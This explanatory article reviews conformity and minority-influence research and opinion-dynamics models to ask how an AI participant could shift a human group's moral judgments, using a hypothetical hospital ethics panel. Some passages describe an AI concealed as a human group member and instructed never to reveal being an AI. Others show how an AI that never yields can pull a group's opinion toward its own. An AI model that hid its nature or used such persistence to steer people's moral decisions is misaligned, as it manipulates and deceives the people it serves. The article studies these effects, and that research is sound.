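# How an AI participant can sway a human group's moral judgment

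## What does it mean for an AI to sway a group's moral judgment?

People settle many moral questions in groups. A family decides whether to end a parent's life support, and a committee decides whether researchers may run an experiment that causes animals pain. Large language models can now follow such discussions and argue in them. An AI participant is an AI system that contributes opinions or arguments to a human group's discussion. Experimenters began fairly recently to study whether an AI participant changes the group's moral judgment, which is its verdict on what is right, wrong, permissible or fair. They have borrowed most of their concepts from older research on conformity, the tendency of people to move their stated judgments toward those of others.

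A hypothetical hospital ethics panel of five must decide which of two patients gets a treatment, because the hospital has enough for only one. The first patient is more likely to recover, but the second has waited longer. Three members privately favour the second patient and two favour the first. Before they vote, the chair asks an AI for its view, and it recommends the first patient because the treatment will probably do more good there.

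Suppose that one of the three then says she agrees with the AI, and the panel votes three to two for the first patient. Saying that the AI swayed the panel could mean several things. What she said aloud changed, and so did the group conclusion, which is what the panel decides together. Her private belief may still be that the second patient had the better claim. The discussion may also have changed in a way that the vote doesn't record. If the AI's answer led the members to talk about survival rates for an hour, perhaps nobody argued about waiting time.

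These outcomes can occur separately. If the AI had left all three members doubtful but persuaded none of them to switch, the vote would have stayed the same even though opinion in the group had shifted considerably. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in student discussions of a self-driving car dilemma. An AI with a supportive manner raised the share of claims that students qualified or backed with reasons, but the students' final choices depended mainly on their initial positions. "Steering" applies only when the AI causes a measurable shift in the group's conclusion in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

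### Normative and informational influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence that could change a panel member's judgment, and most later work starts from this distinction. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The panel member may side with the AI because the chair plainly trusts it and she does not want to look obstinate, which is normative influence, or because she thinks it has better evidence about outcomes than she does, which is informational influence. Often both will be true.

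To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard used Solomon Asch's task, in which a student matches the length of a line after hearing other people agree on an obviously wrong answer. Each of the 101 students made two series of 18 judgments, and the others answered wrongly on 12 of the 18 in each series. Some students sat face to face with three accomplices of the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed them what the other three had supposedly answered. The experimenters told some of these anonymous students that they belonged to a group, and that the five most accurate groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets. In another variation, students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's.

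| Condition | Mean errors in the others' direction |
|---|---|
| Anonymous, competing as a group | 12.47 |
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Face to face, own answer first written and signed | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written and signed | 1.38 |

Students in the group condition made twice as many errors as anonymous students who had no group, even though the prize rewarded accuracy and their group had existed for only a few minutes. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison condition did. The extra errors were a result of normative influence.

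The evidence for informational influence comes from the anonymous students. They had much less to fear from the others' disapproval, but they still made almost six errors, while people who judge the lines alone make fewer than one. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the others' answers as evidence. That inference is a little loose. By the experimenters' own account, many of the students did not realise that the others could not identify them, so some normative pressure probably remained.

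Deutsch and Gerard also considered influence from a machine. If a trusted measuring instrument's reading contradicts someone's judgment of which of two lines is longer, that person may well give way, but the influence "could hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". By contrast, *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions with generative AI, argues that such systems could exert both informational and normative influence, because they argue in a human-like manner. An AI can also influence a group indirectly. Once it has recommended the first patient, the two members who already held that view have an ally, and a third member may give way to those two rather than to the AI.

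### Compliance and conversion

Normative and informational influence are causes. Compliance and conversion are results, and the difference between them lies in what happens to the private belief.

Compliance is public agreement without private change. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes an early experiment of his that shows why this distinction is needed. Schoolchildren heard a talk about comic books that went against their opinions, then wrote essays giving their own views. Some had strong instructions and an assured reward for supporting the speaker, while others had a much freer choice. The children under pressure agreed with the speaker more often in their essays, but the freer children's attitudes had changed more on a later questionnaire. According to Kelman's theory, compliant behaviour lasts only as long as the influencing party can observe it. In a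 second experiment, students heard a recorded speaker who seemed to control resources that mattered to them, and his influence showed only when they answered under his surveillance. The influence of a speaker they found credible showed even when nobody was watching and nothing reminded them of him.

Conversion is a private change of mind, which may come later and without any public agreement. In *Studies in Social Influence*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), who studied how lone dissenters affect other people, describe it as a person taking up another view "without necessarily being aware of the change or forced to make it". Conversion is easy to miss, so researchers have had to look for it in private answers, after a delay, or on related questions that the dissenter never addressed (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016, *Minority Influence*). For example, a panel member might argue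 against the AI all afternoon and vote for the second patient, so that the minutes show no influence, but then give more weight to the chance of recovery in a different case a month later.

Much research measures only what people say publicly. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, participants judged the characters of people in short stories, first privately and later aloud, after confederates had given a different verdict. When the confederates were real people, participants agreed with them 43% of the time. Because the study compared private answers with later public ones, it shows that participants changed what they said, but not whether they changed what they believed. We can't assume that they did, because earlier findings conflict. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, a doctoral thesis (Keshmirian, 2021), contrasts two earlier studies. In one, people's private moral opinions followed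 the publicly announced majority, while in the other, people adjusted what they said to suit an observer but kept their own view.

### The roles an AI can have

The panel's chair asked the AI for advice, but an AI can also take part in a group in other roles. Its role determines which of the outcomes it can affect directly.

An AI with a vote can alter the group's conclusion even if nobody changes their mind. The panel initially favored the second patient three to two, so a sixth vote from the AI for the first patient would produce a tie. An AI advisor can affect the decision only by influencing what at least one member says or believes.

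A facilitator manages or summarises the discussion and is not supposed to take a side. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) gives a strict version of this rule. Its AI is told not to argue for or against the policy under discussion, praise or criticise the user's stance, try to make anyone less extreme, or invent counterarguments just to challenge the user. A facilitator that followed all of these instructions would still have some influence over which reasons members discuss, because it would choose which question comes next and what goes into a summary.

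An AI can also be a concealed member of the group, one that the others take for a person. Jin and colleagues' system, built on GPT-5, made small language mistakes and was instructed never to mention being an AI. Concealment lets an experimenter keep people's attitudes toward AI from affecting the result. But people do respond differently when they think they are dealing with an AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), where people and AI agents had to converge on a shared description, participants were less willing to adopt an expression if they believed an AI had produced it. An effect found with a hidden AI may therefore be smaller on a panel that knows one of its members is an AI.

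### Measuring movement without an answer key

Deutsch and Gerard could count errors because the length of a line can be measured, but a moral question has no agreed correct answer. Keshmirian uses an older classification that places group tasks on a scale from "intellective", meaning they have a demonstrably correct solution, to "judgmental", meaning they are matters of taste. Moral questions fall between the two. People defend their answers with reasons and facts, which they don't seriously do for matters of taste, but they share no standard for proving an answer correct. Events can prove the AI's forecast of the first patient's recovery wrong, but not its claim that recovery should count for more than waiting. A study can therefore show that the panel moved, and how far, but not whether its judgment became more or less correct.

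Researchers get around this by choosing a reference point. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) first had a control group answer a set of moral dilemmas without outside influence. They then showed other participants answers that went against the control group's usual ones, and counted agreement with these contrary answers as conformity. This is a sensible measure of influence but not of mistakes, since the baseline is only what people tend to say when left alone.

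The other common tool is the individual-group-individual design. Each person answers privately, the group discusses the question and usually settles on a joint answer, and then each person answers privately again. Keshmirian ran it with 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. They rated how acceptable it was for a character to break a moral rule for the benefit of a larger number, discussed half of the scenarios and agreed on a group rating, then rated every scenario again alone. The joint ratings were more utilitarian than the private ones, meaning that they leaned further toward whatever did the most good for the most people and away from the "deontological" answer, which is to refuse to break the rule. The second private ratings did not show this shift. Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami attributed this to normative conformity, in which people consent to a group verdict that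 they do not necessarily accept themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces the highlights of their paper.

Informational influence should pull the second private answer toward the group's verdict, whereas after normative influence people should go back to their own view. The test is good but not decisive, because Keshmirian points out that groups may also reduce the stress of a hard choice, which would make a harsh option easier to endorse until people were alone again. They would then return to their old answer even if they had never wanted the group's approval.

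Giving a private answer first may itself make people harder to sway. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students were influenced much less once they had written an answer down, even on a pad they wiped clean after every trial. Studies that begin by recording everyone's view may therefore understate how far an AI would move a panel whose members arrive undecided.

An experiment on AI influence also needs groups with no AI in them, because discussion among humans shifts moral judgments by itself, and not always in the same direction. Keshmirian's groups became more utilitarian. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% when people responded by intuition to 43.7% after they deliberated alone and 37.0% after group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* also found adults less likely to choose the utilitarian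 option in a group than alone. The adolescents showed no overall shift because about as many changed in one direction as in the other. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found groups more sensitive to consequences than individuals and no less attached to moral norms. If the ethics panel moves toward favoring the patient with the better prognosis after hearing the AI, it might have done so without the AI.

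The control group also has to fit the question. Jin and colleagues compared trios of humans with trios of two humans and an AI, so their results describe what happens when an AI replaces a third person. The hospital added an AI to its panel without removing anyone, so the right comparison is the same five people judging the same case without the AI.

### Good reasons and other causes

If the member who changed sides really did change her mind, there are several possible causes. She may have been persuaded by a reason. For example, the AI may have pointed out that the treatment seldom helps people in the second patient's condition, and she may have checked this and found it decisive by her own standards. But the AI may also have repeated its recommendation each time the discussion returned to the choice, until it began to sound like something the group already accepted. The chair may have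 introduced the AI as a system that outperforms specialists; *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* cites research in which presenting an AI agent as superior had a considerable effect on people's decisions. Or she may have thought the AI's messages came from a colleague on another ward.

Informational influence includes cases on both sides of this boundary, since a person may weigh an argument or simply take a presumed expert's verdict as evidence. Whether a committee is ever right to defer to an AI in that way is a separate, normative question. A rough test is whether the same reason would have moved a group member if she had heard it once, from a speaker of no particular standing, and had known whether that speaker was a human or an AI.

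Nobody can rerun the meeting to find out, but experimenters can vary one factor at a time. Venerina and colleagues gave some participants an AI's bare verdicts and others similar verdicts with a sentence or two of justification, and the justified verdicts swayed people more. The justifications named ethical principles such as double effect, which makes the permissibility of an action depend on its intent, so participants may have been persuaded because the arguments were good or because they sounded learned. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would need a third condition in which the AI gives justifications of the same length and tone that do not support its verdict.

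## When does a lone dissenter change a human group's mind?

An AI participant is usually one voice among several people, so its closest human counterpart is the lone dissenter. Psychologists first studied how groups put pressure on dissenters, and only later asked whether a dissenter could also put pressure on the group.

### Asch's lines and the effect of one ally

Deutsch and Gerard borrowed their line-matching task from Solomon Asch, who wanted to know whether a person would contradict a unanimous group about something he could plainly see. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and had them call out their answers in turn. All but one were working with Asch. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. In 12 of the rounds, the others all chose the same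 wrong line, which differed in length from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch.

Asch tested 123 students in this way, and 36.8% of their answers on those rounds were errors in the majority's direction, compared with less than 1% among students who judged alone. Most answers were still correct. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and a similar share gave in on eight or more of the 12 rounds.

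The interviews afterwards make these figures harder to interpret. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that some students gave in because they decided they must be wrong, and others because they did not want to spoil the results. Some of those who held out had also come to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. They changed their private belief without changing their public answer, which is the reverse of compliance.

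Asch then varied how many people contradicted the student. One person had almost no effect. Two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but adding more made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors.

This ally helped even when he was wrong. In one variation he chose a line even further off than the majority's, and the students' errors still fell to 9%. If the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student's errors rose to about the level found with no ally. They rose less if the ally left for an appointment with the dean.

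A lone dissenter in Asch's experiments therefore had little power to persuade others but made it much easier for someone who already disagreed with the group to say so. On an ethics panel, a member who speaks up for the second patient may change the vote without changing anyone's mind, because a colleague who privately agreed no longer has to be the first to say so.

### The people who called blue slides green

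In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by putting the confederates in the minority. According to Butera and colleagues' summary, each group had four real participants and two confederates. All six first passed a colour vision test in front of one another, so nobody could later dismiss an odd answer as colour blindness. They then named the colour of a series of blue slides of varying brightness. In the consistent condition, the confederates called every slide green. In the inconsistent condition, they said green two thirds of the time and blue otherwise. The control groups had no confederates, and their members answered privately.

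Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, repeated the experiment and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants.

| Experiment | Condition | Participants' "green" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Two consistent confederates, four participants | 8.42% |
| 1969 | Two inconsistent confederates, four participants | 1.25% |
| 1969 | Control | 0.25% |
| 1976 | Two consistent confederates, four participants | 10.07% |
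| 1976 | Two inconsistent confederates, four participants | 0.75% |
| 1976 | Four consistent confederates, two participants | 40.16% |
| 1976 | Four inconsistent confederates, two participants | 12.07% |
| 1976 | Control | 1.22% |

The consistent minority had a small effect, and the experimenters detected none from a minority that wavered. Even a wavering majority drew slightly more agreement than a consistent minority. Each minority had two people, so the results are weak evidence about someone who dissents alone.

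Moscovici was more interested in a second, apparently unrelated test, in which each participant privately named the colours of disks in the blue-green range. Those who had sat with the consistent minority called more of the disks green than the control participants did. In the 1969 study, this shift was strongest among people who had never said "green" in the group. In the 1976 study, only the consistent minority produced the shift, even though the consistent majority had drawn four times as much open agreement.

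### Conversion theory

Moscovici's explanation, conversion theory, holds that people deal with a majority and a minority by different mental routes. Moscovici and Personnaz set out both.

When most of a group contradicts someone, he assumes its answer is the normal one and probably the correct one, and he wonders why he doesn't see what the others see. He focuses on the difference between his answer and theirs, which he removes by complying and giving their answer. But he hasn't looked at the slide again, so his own judgment of it is unchanged when he is next alone.

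When one or two people contradict most of a group, the others first assume that the dissenters are wrong. They keep that view if the dissenters waver. But if the dissenters stick to their answer, and nobody can blame it on bad motives or bad eyesight, the others begin to suspect that the dissenters may have a point and look more closely at what they are judging. They avoid agreeing aloud, since that would make them deviants too. However, trying to see what the dissenters see changes how they later judge similar things in private, a change called conversion.

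Butera and colleagues also describe an experiment by Personnaz and Guillon that tested the claim about attention on a moral question, abortion. Either one participant who supported abortion argued with three confederates who opposed it, or three such participants argued with one confederate. The researchers then played back a recording and asked the participants what they had been thinking and feeling at each point. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of participants facing a lone opponent turned increasingly to the opponent's arguments, while those of participants facing three opponents turned to their relations with the others. These results fit the theory well.

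The evidence that perception itself changes has held up badly. Moscovici and Personnaz admitted that the disk test might show only that participants had picked up the habit of saying "green", so they looked for a measure that this habit could not affect. They chose afterimages. After staring at a blue slide, people briefly see a white screen as yellow-orange, and after a green slide they see it as red-purple. Moscovici and Personnaz paired each participant with one confederate who called a blue slide green, and told the participant that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier viewers had agreed with her. Hardly any participants called the slide green aloud. But when the confederate supposedly held the minority view, participants' reported afterimages shifted toward red-purple, most clearly after she had left the room.

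Two other teams repeated the experiment almost at once. One found the same shift with both majorities and minorities, and the other found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who stared at it harder would report a redder afterimage. When he used a pure blue slide, the shift reversed. Conversion theory predicts that people will look harder when they face a minority, but Martin found that they also did so when they faced a majority.

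### One process or two?

Some critics doubted that minority influence needs a separate theory. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that the influence of either a majority or a minority is the product of its sources' strength (such as their status or power), immediacy, and number. Each additional person adds something, but less than the one before. The impact of *N* people is *sN^t*, where *s* is the impact of one person and *t* is less than one. If *t* were a half, four people would have twice the impact of one. On this view, a minority has less influence simply because it has fewer members and its influence is spread over more listeners.

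This formula is simple, and it correctly predicts that the majority in the 1976 experiment would draw more open agreement. It fits Asch's figures less well, because his third opponent added about 18 percentage points to the error rate, while the second had added less than 14. The formula also doesn't explain why a minority would do relatively better when people answer indirectly or in private.

Wood, Lundgren and colleagues (1994) pooled 97 experiments in *Minority Influence: A Meta-Analytic Review* to test whether minorities really do better there. They separated measures in which people stated their view on the issue publicly, stated it privately, or answered a related question without noticing the connection. If a dissenter had argued that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution, for instance, a measure of this last, indirect kind might ask whether individuals are.

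Minorities had their greatest effect on the indirect private measures, as Moscovici's conversion theory predicts, and minorities that seemed especially consistent had more influence than others. But *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) reports two results from the same analysis that fit the theory less well. Majorities had more influence than minorities when people answered directly, in private as well as in public, so majority influence is more than public compliance. The two did not differ on the indirect measures, where conversion theory predicts that minorities will have more influence and theories based on the number of people on each side predict that majorities will.

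When asked directly, people were as reluctant to agree with a minority in private as in public, so worry about what others would think can't have been the only reason. Wood and her colleagues suggest that people don't want to see themselves as siding with a deviant group. If so, a minority's arguments may persuade about as well as a majority's, but people are less willing to admit, even to themselves, that a minority persuaded them.

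People also think about an issue when a majority disagrees with them, though conversion theory tends to deny this. Wood, Pool and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen and Wilder in which everyone else in a group claimed to be unwilling to "go out of my way" for another person at the cost of some enjoyment. Participants decided that the phrase must mean something like risking one's life, which allowed them to agree. When one other person sided with them, they kept to the ordinary meaning of being inconvenienced. In a moral discussion, a majority may therefore change how a member understands the question without changing her principles, and a single ally can prevent this.

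Later experiments suggest that whether people think harder about a majority's argument or a minority's depends on the topic. Martin and Hewstone found that a majority prompted more thought when it argued for something that would have bad consequences for the participants personally, such as, at the time, a single European currency. A minority prompted more thought about legalising voluntary euthanasia, where participants had no such stake. Many questions before an ethics committee resemble the euthanasia case, since the members seldom bear the consequences themselves.

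### What makes a dissenter hard to dismiss

Both camps can accept that some dissenters do much better than others. Consistency is the condition with the most evidence behind it, and a dissenter can be consistent while giving different answers, as long as the answers follow a principle. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki ran a version of the colour experiment in which the confederates either called every slide green or followed a rule, such as green for bright slides and green-blue for dim ones. The confederates who followed a rule seemed more confident and swayed more of the participants' answers. Observers apparently look for a principle behind the answers. A panel member who argues that waiting time should count, and can say when it should not, is consistent in this sense.

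Rigidity works against a minority. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts from groups with unpopular positions, such as environmentalists and antimilitarists, and changed only the slogans. In some, the group was "absolutely" in favour of all its demands, while in others it was "rather" in favour of some of them. Readers found both versions equally consistent, but they agreed openly more often with the flexible one. On indirect measures, the two versions usually had equal influence. A minority that seems dogmatic can even push people away from its position.

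Textbooks add that a minority is more persuasive when it appears to make a sacrifice. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists two related qualities: appearing unbiased rather than self-interested, and standing firm against hostility. The reasoning is that someone who suffers for an opinion probably holds it sincerely, since she would have dropped it if she had other motives. The afterimage experiment offers slight support. Participants thought the confederate less competent but more convincing when she represented a minority, though neither difference reached the usual level of statistical significance.

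A dissenter's influence may also depend on whether they belong to the group. David and Turner found delayed private change only when the minority came from the participants' own side, and people rejected outsiders' messages at every stage. But Butera and colleagues point out that minorities from outside have sometimes produced considerable conversion. An unpopular dissenter can also drive away people who already agree. Wood, Pool and colleagues found that students moved away from their own opinion when they learned that it was shared by a minority group they disliked and cared about being different from.

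A dissenter also needs the others to have no easy explanation for why she might be wrong. Mugny showed this with a task like Asch's. In the ordinary version, the minority had hidden influence, while the majority won only open agreement. He then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions and let them check some with a ruler. Among these participants, the minority had neither kind of influence and the majority had both. When people can easily explain how someone could be mistaken, they assume the minority is mistaken.

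### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Many advisers recommend appointing a devil's advocate because dissent is useful and most groups have too little of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could have the same effect as a real dissenter. In an earlier experiment she ran with Wachtler, people looked for a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones while confederates proposed answers. People copied the confederates' answers more often when the confederates were a majority of four than when they were a minority of two. But those who heard the minority found more correct answers that nobody had proposed, even when the minority was wrong. Nemeth concluded that dissenters help mainly by making others think more widely, whether or not those others come to agree with them.

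To compare the two kinds of dissenter, she had to keep their arguments the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she did it. Each participant considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other group members but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low, and a third wanted it to be high. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Afterwards everyone listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers noted which were original and which repeated something already said.

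The appointed critic mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The sincere dissenter used exactly the same words but did more to broaden their thinking.

A follow-up experiment is evidence against the idea that the devil's advocate failed because listeners assumed he did not mean it. Nemeth's team told some participants that the advocate held the position he had been assigned, told others that he held the opposite one, and told a third group nothing about his views. This time the researchers judged the number and quality of the solutions that participants produced, and the authentic dissenter outperformed all three advocates. Even the advocate known to believe his position did less well when listeners knew he was also playing a role. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains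 that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

She measured the quality of people's thinking, not whether the group adopted the dissenter's view. A sincere dissenter could do better than a devil's advocate on that measure and still be less likely to win a vote.

### Juries, proofs and moral dilemmas

Dissenters usually lose. In about nine jury trials out of ten, the verdict that most jurors favour on the first ballot becomes the final verdict. Nemeth takes this as a sign of "the enormous power of the majority", and it probably is, but pressure may not explain all of it. Jurors hear the same evidence, and evidence strong enough to convince eight of them before deliberation may well convince the other four during it. When a jury fails to reach a verdict, it is usually because one or two people will not give way. If the verdict must be unanimous, a lone juror can block a decision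 much more easily than she can reverse it.

Yet in a group working on a mathematics problem, a single member with the right answer can often persuade everyone else. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) argued that one correct member is enough when the answer is demonstrable, which requires four conditions. The members must share a system for settling the question, such as the rules of algebra. They must have enough information to reach the answer within that system. Those who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer. And the member who has it must have the ability, time and motivation to show it to the others.

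Laughlin's distinction between "intellective" and "judgmental" tasks, which Keshmirian used, rests on these conditions. Moral questions usually don't meet the first, so a dissenter on the ethics panel cannot prove her case as a mathematician could. The others rely on reasons they find plausible and on how many people hold each view. This explanation is persuasive but partly untested, even for problems with demonstrable answers. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers have directly observed whether members with the correct answer demonstrate their solutions to the others.

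If people rely on how many others agree when they can't get proof, a unanimous group should be able to sway moral judgments as it swayed judgments of lines in Asch's experiments. Kundu and Cummins (2013) tested this with Asch's method. Participants judged moral dilemmas either alone or among confederates who gave the opposite of the usual verdict on most of the dilemmas. Compared with people who answered alone, those in the group found usually acceptable actions less permissible when the confederates objected to them, and usually unacceptable actions more permissible when the confederates approved.

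Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a similar test over video calls with 120 adults. In the group condition, four confederates answered each dilemma aloud before the participant did. In one dilemma, a surgeon's co-worker is about to end a coma patient's life support and use his organs to save five accident victims. All four confederates said it was not acceptable for the surgeon to stop the co-worker. Participants conformed on half of the test dilemmas and across the set as a whole. Because they answered aloud, the result does not show whether they believed what they said.

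The effect may be weaker for an AI that communicates in writing. Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors mention an experiment by Lisciandra and colleagues, who found moral conformity when people spoke their answers in a group but none when they read the confederates' answers on a screen and typed their own. Other researchers have changed people's moral judgments using only written statistics about what most people think, so text can work, but perhaps less dependably. The content of the majority's view may matter too. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2016) found that people conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones, which judge an act by its results.

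All of these moral experiments put a lone participant against a majority. They show that people shift their moral judgments toward the majority's, which puts a dissenter without allies at a disadvantage.

### Which of these conditions an AI meets

An AI can repeat a position at every turn without getting tired, losing its temper or worrying about whether the others still like it. It can also reword its case and concede side issues while keeping its conclusion, much like Mugny's flexible minorities. These abilities help only if the AI does keep its conclusion. An AI that gave way whenever a member objected would resemble the confederates who said "blue" a third of the time and had almost no influence.

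An AI probably can't show that it is making a sacrifice, because it gives up nothing by holding out. Colleagues can't punish it by excluding it or denying it a promotion, so its persistence is poor evidence of conviction. It may still seem disinterested, because it has no patient or career to protect, unless the members suspect that the company behind it has interests of its own.

An AI dissenter's sincerity is hard to establish. An AI instructed to oppose the majority is a devil's advocate in Nemeth's sense, and announcing that it really holds the view might help no more than it did in her follow-up. Even if nobody has instructed it to disagree, the members may doubt that it believes anything. But an AI will defend its position for as long as anyone challenges it, so Nemeth's complaint that one cannot argue with someone who is pretending may apply less to an AI than to a human devil's advocate.

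It is also uncertain whether people will see an AI as a member of the group, and much may depend on whether they treat it as a colleague or as office software. People who know that language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently can dismiss its dissent as an error, and a ready explanation of this kind destroyed the minority's influence in Mugny's illusion experiment. Asch's result about allies suggests that an AI might also free a hesitant member to speak just by disagreeing with everyone else, but if she doesn't count the AI as a dissenter, she still faces a unanimous group. Researchers have begun to test AI dissenters directly.

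## How do small shifts in each member add up to a group decision?

The consistent minorities in Moscovici's colour experiments changed only about one answer in ten. If an AI participant moved the members of a committee by a similarly small amount, the effect on the committee's decision could be negligible or decisive, depending on how the committee combines its members' views. Psychologists and mathematicians built simple models of that step without AI in mind, but the models give definite predictions about a participant that argues at length and never changes its position.

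### Votes and decision schemes

In 1973, the psychologist James Davis proposed a general way to describe group decisions in *Group decision and social interaction*. A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group outcome for every way the members' initial preferences could divide. For example, five panel members choosing which of two patients should get a treatment can divide in six ways, with anywhere from zero to five favouring the first patient. Under a strict majority scheme, the first patient gets the treatment whenever three or more members favour him. Under another scheme, a group that splits three to two might follow its majority only three times out of four.

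A group's decisions can fit a scheme that the group never adopted as a rule or even noticed. Researchers can compare the predictions of several schemes with the decisions that real groups made to see which scheme fits. *A primer of social decision scheme theory* (Stasser, 1999) calls this competitive model-testing.

Suppose that each panel member independently has a 40% chance of favouring the first patient. The chance that at least three of the five do so is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵, or about 32%. If an AI raises each member's chance to 50%, the first patient's chance of winning the vote also rises to 50%. A 10-point increase in each member's chance of favouring the patient therefore raises the patient's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points.

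The same individual shift has quite different effects under other schemes.

| Scheme for a group of five | First patient's chance, members at 40% | First patient's chance, members at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A member picked at random decides | 40% | 50% |
| Majority | 32% | 50% |
| First patient needs all five | 1% | 3% |
| First patient needs only one supporter | 92% | 97% |

The case in the last row resembles a mathematics problem, where one member with the right answer can often convince the rest. According to a Salem Press reference article on group decisions, Davis and his colleagues showed when groups adopt the majority's preference and when they adopt that of the member with the best answer.

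Majority voting magnifies individual shifts only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If each member's chance of favouring the first patient rises from 85% to 95%, his chance of winning rises by less than three points, because he was almost certain to win anyway. Near an even split, the effect grows with group size. With eleven members, raising each member's chance of favouring him from 40% to 50% raises the group's chance of choosing him from 25% to 50%.

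The calculation also assumes that the members decide independently, but people who have heard the same AI and the same colleagues probably don't. If all five always ended up on the same side, the group's chance would equal the individual's, and the group would shift no more than each member does. A real panel lies somewhere between these two cases, so 18 points is better read as an upper figure for a panel of this size than as a forecast.

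An AI with a vote can change the outcome without persuading anyone. If it votes with four humans who are each equally likely to favour either patient, the humans split two to two in 6 of the 16 possible arrangements, so the AI decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. If it always votes for the first patient, he wins 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the fifth voter is another undecided human. If each human has only a 40% chance of favouring him, replacing the fifth human with the AI raises his chance of winning from 32% to 52%.

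A human in the fifth seat would be decisive just as often. But different panels would have different people in that seat, and their differing opinions would partly cancel out across many decisions, whereas one AI system could cast the same vote in every decision.

### Opinions that move by averaging

Decision schemes start from preferences and end with an outcome, and they contain nothing about the conversation in between. Another family of models describes how opinions change from one round of discussion to the next. In the DeGroot model, which bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added the idea that people remain attached to the opinion they started with. *Learning hidden influences in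 large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives their rule as:

xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(k) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, with each person's weights adding up to one. The susceptibility λᵢ runs from 0, for someone whose opinion never changes, to 1, for someone with no attachment to their starting opinion. If everyone's susceptibility is 1, the rule is the DeGroot model.

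Suppose a panel rates two patients' claims on a scale from 0, meaning the second patient clearly has the better claim, to 100, meaning the first does. All the humans start at 20. The AI starts at 100 and stays there. Each human gives the AI a weight of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 among the humans, herself included. Because the humans all start at 20 and follow the same rule, they move together. Their next opinion is λ × (0.9 × current opinion + 0.1 × 100) + (1 − λ) × 20, where λ is the weight each human puts on the panel's current opinions and 1 − λ is the weight she puts on her own starting opinion. They stop moving at (20 − 10λ) ÷ (1 − 0.9λ), where the next opinion equals the current one.

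| Humans' susceptibility | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 45 | 58 |
| 1 | 28 | 53 | 100 |

The three panels differ little after one round but end up far apart. With full susceptibility, the gap between the humans and the AI shrinks by a tenth every round, and nothing pulls the humans back toward their original views, so they eventually adopt the AI's view completely. The same would happen more slowly if they gave the AI a weight of only 0.01. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but real groups often fail to agree however long they talk. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) cites evidence that this is usually because people are attached to their own opinions, rather than because they have too little contact. Susceptibilities below 1 are therefore more realistic.

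Even then, the AI can have much more influence than the weight people give it. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. In the example, the AI's share of that average is 9% when susceptibility is 0.5 and 47% when it is 0.9, although each human gives it a weight of only 10% in each round. The AI influences each member directly and again through colleagues whose opinions it has already moved.

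A single human who is as immovable as the AI limits this effect. Suppose one member stays at 20 whatever happens, and the others, who are fully susceptible, give her and the AI a weight of 0.1 each. The others then settle at 60, halfway between her and the AI, instead of at the AI's 100.

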